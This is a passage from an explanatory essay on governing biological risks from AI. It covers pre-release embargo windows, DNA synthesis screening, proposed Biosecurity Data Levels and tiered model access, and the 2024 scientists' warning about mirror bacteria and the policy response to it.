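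Some outsiders test models before release, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra, but they depend on the company for access. The company also benefits from a finding of low risk, which lets it release the product with fewer restrictions. A scientist has a similar interest in publishing, but far more money is at stake for the company.

OpenAI has also set up a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, which gives trusted developers and government partners access to its more capable life-science tools. According to Benjamin Trump and colleagues, OpenAI promises to share general findings and methods when that would help others govern the technology without creating an information hazard. OpenAI therefore decides whether a finding is safe to share, as a journal editor used to do. It probably knows more about its model than any editor would, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it withheld a result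 for being dangerous or for being embarrassing.

Benjamin Trump and colleagues use the term "embargo window" for the time between a company's discovery of a worrying ability in a model and the model's general release. Anthropic used such a period for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was good at finding flaws in software. It first gave access to about 50 partners, who could repair the flaws, and later to about 150 more. On 2 June 2026 a presidential order created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order is about cybersecurity, though, and assessing a biological risk can take months.

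They want companies to use the embargo to work on defences, such as better DNA screening. A company would write down which ability had caused concern and what had to happen before release. Independent auditors would check the work, and the company would publish a general account of what had changed. They also want to admit public-health agencies, diagnostic laboratories and scientists from regions likely to suffer in an outbreak, which would partly meet the democratic objection of Eyal and colleagues. Benjamin Trump and colleagues warn that without such conditions, a company could use an embargo to protect itself from competitors or legal liability.

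The heads of AI companies have asked for rules on synthetic DNA, which other companies sell. According to Nextgov, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders. In 2018 Esvelt already wanted all suppliers to screen. Screening works no matter which AI model produced a design, even if nobody reviewed the model, but the Microsoft study shows that screening software needs constant repair.

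### Graded access to data

If a model's abilities come from its training data, controlling the data might be easier than controlling every model. After the Asilomar anniversary meeting in 2025, more than 100 researchers backed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, took up the appeal. Its co-authors include Michael Imperiale and Robert Pollack, whose telephone call in 1971 helped persuade Paul Berg to postpone his experiment.

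The longer proposal by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Higher levels cover data expected to contribute more to a dangerous ability, up to level 4, which covers data on what makes viruses with pandemic potential worse than their known natural forms. The rules would apply to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public.

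For the most sensitive data, researchers would use a secure computer system run by somebody else. They would send their program to the data and get back only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patients' records in England, Wales and the United States, although not to train large AI models. This arrangement improves on sending redacted details to approved readers, because those readers could copy them.

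Bloomfield and colleagues designed the scheme expecting AI models to need data from experiments on how viruses behave, not just genetic sequences, to gain the most dangerous abilities. This may be wrong, since they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach continues to improve, the scheme will restrict the wrong data and they will have to revise it. They also want to lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because quick sharing saves lives. This is sensible, but the restrictions could hardly be reimposed after the outbreak.

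Supporters argue that controls could increase sharing overall. EBRC (2026), a US engineering biology consortium, wants the federal government to build a system of graded access, which it thinks would make it safe to open data that agencies now hold separately. A single federal system would spare each laboratory the cost of its own. However, people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that foreign scientists might not trust a US government platform. One said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear of funding cuts or intimidation because of their research interests.

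Carter and Butchello propose a similar system for the models themselves, with four risk levels. Only tools in the lowest level would be completely open. For the rest, developers would check who the users were, but could check less strictly when the model ran on the developer's own computers, where the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Their six case studies suggest that the difficult part is deciding which level a tool belongs in. Most organisations had judged the risk case by case with little guidance, much as journal editors had after 2003.

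Some organisations already give users different levels of access. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* is a form for scientists who want to use its models with restricted keywords or sequences, and approval can take up to 30 days. The US Government's new review body also has a 30-day limit for urgent cases.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet build. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might miss it, and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals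 and plants with little to stop it.

They thought building one would take at least another decade and a great deal of money. They asked scientists not to try and funders not to pay for it unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check their reasoning.

Publishing the warning was risky because anyone could learn from it that mirror bacteria might make a terrible weapon. But the idea of mirror life was decades old, and scientists were already working towards it for peaceful reasons. The warning supplied no missing fact, and making a mirror organism would still take years of difficult work. Secrecy would also have left other laboratories to continue without knowing the danger, as Australian officials had feared with the mousepox result. And because nobody had yet made a mirror organism, no one had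 to give up publishing a finished paper. Szilard had tried to organise restraint at a similarly early stage, but he was asking rivals to withhold results they already had.

The group was broader than the one at Asilomar in 1975. Some signatories, notably Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells and were now arguing against their own research plans, which makes it hard to accuse them of self-interest. Others were immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity experts. Drew Endy, Kevin Esvelt, Tom Inglesby and David Relman, who had all criticised the handling of earlier findings, also signed. Almost all the signatories were still scientists, but they called for a wider discussion before anyone went further.

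Some critics thought the alarm was premature. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on them. Such molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they cannot reproduce. The 38 who raised the alarm had not asked for a ban on the molecules either. The two sides disagree about where research should stop, because each better mirror-image component is useful by itself but also brings a complete mirror organism closer.

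The US government has since adopted part of the proposal. Footnotes in its July 2026 policy count the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. The ban came roughly 19 months after the warning and well before anyone could have made such an organism, whereas the first rules on bird flu research came after two teams had finished their experiments. The footnotes do not mention mirror-image molecules, so a chemist may not know how close to a living cell federally funded work can come. Companies and foreign laboratories that take no American money can still try to build a mirror organism.
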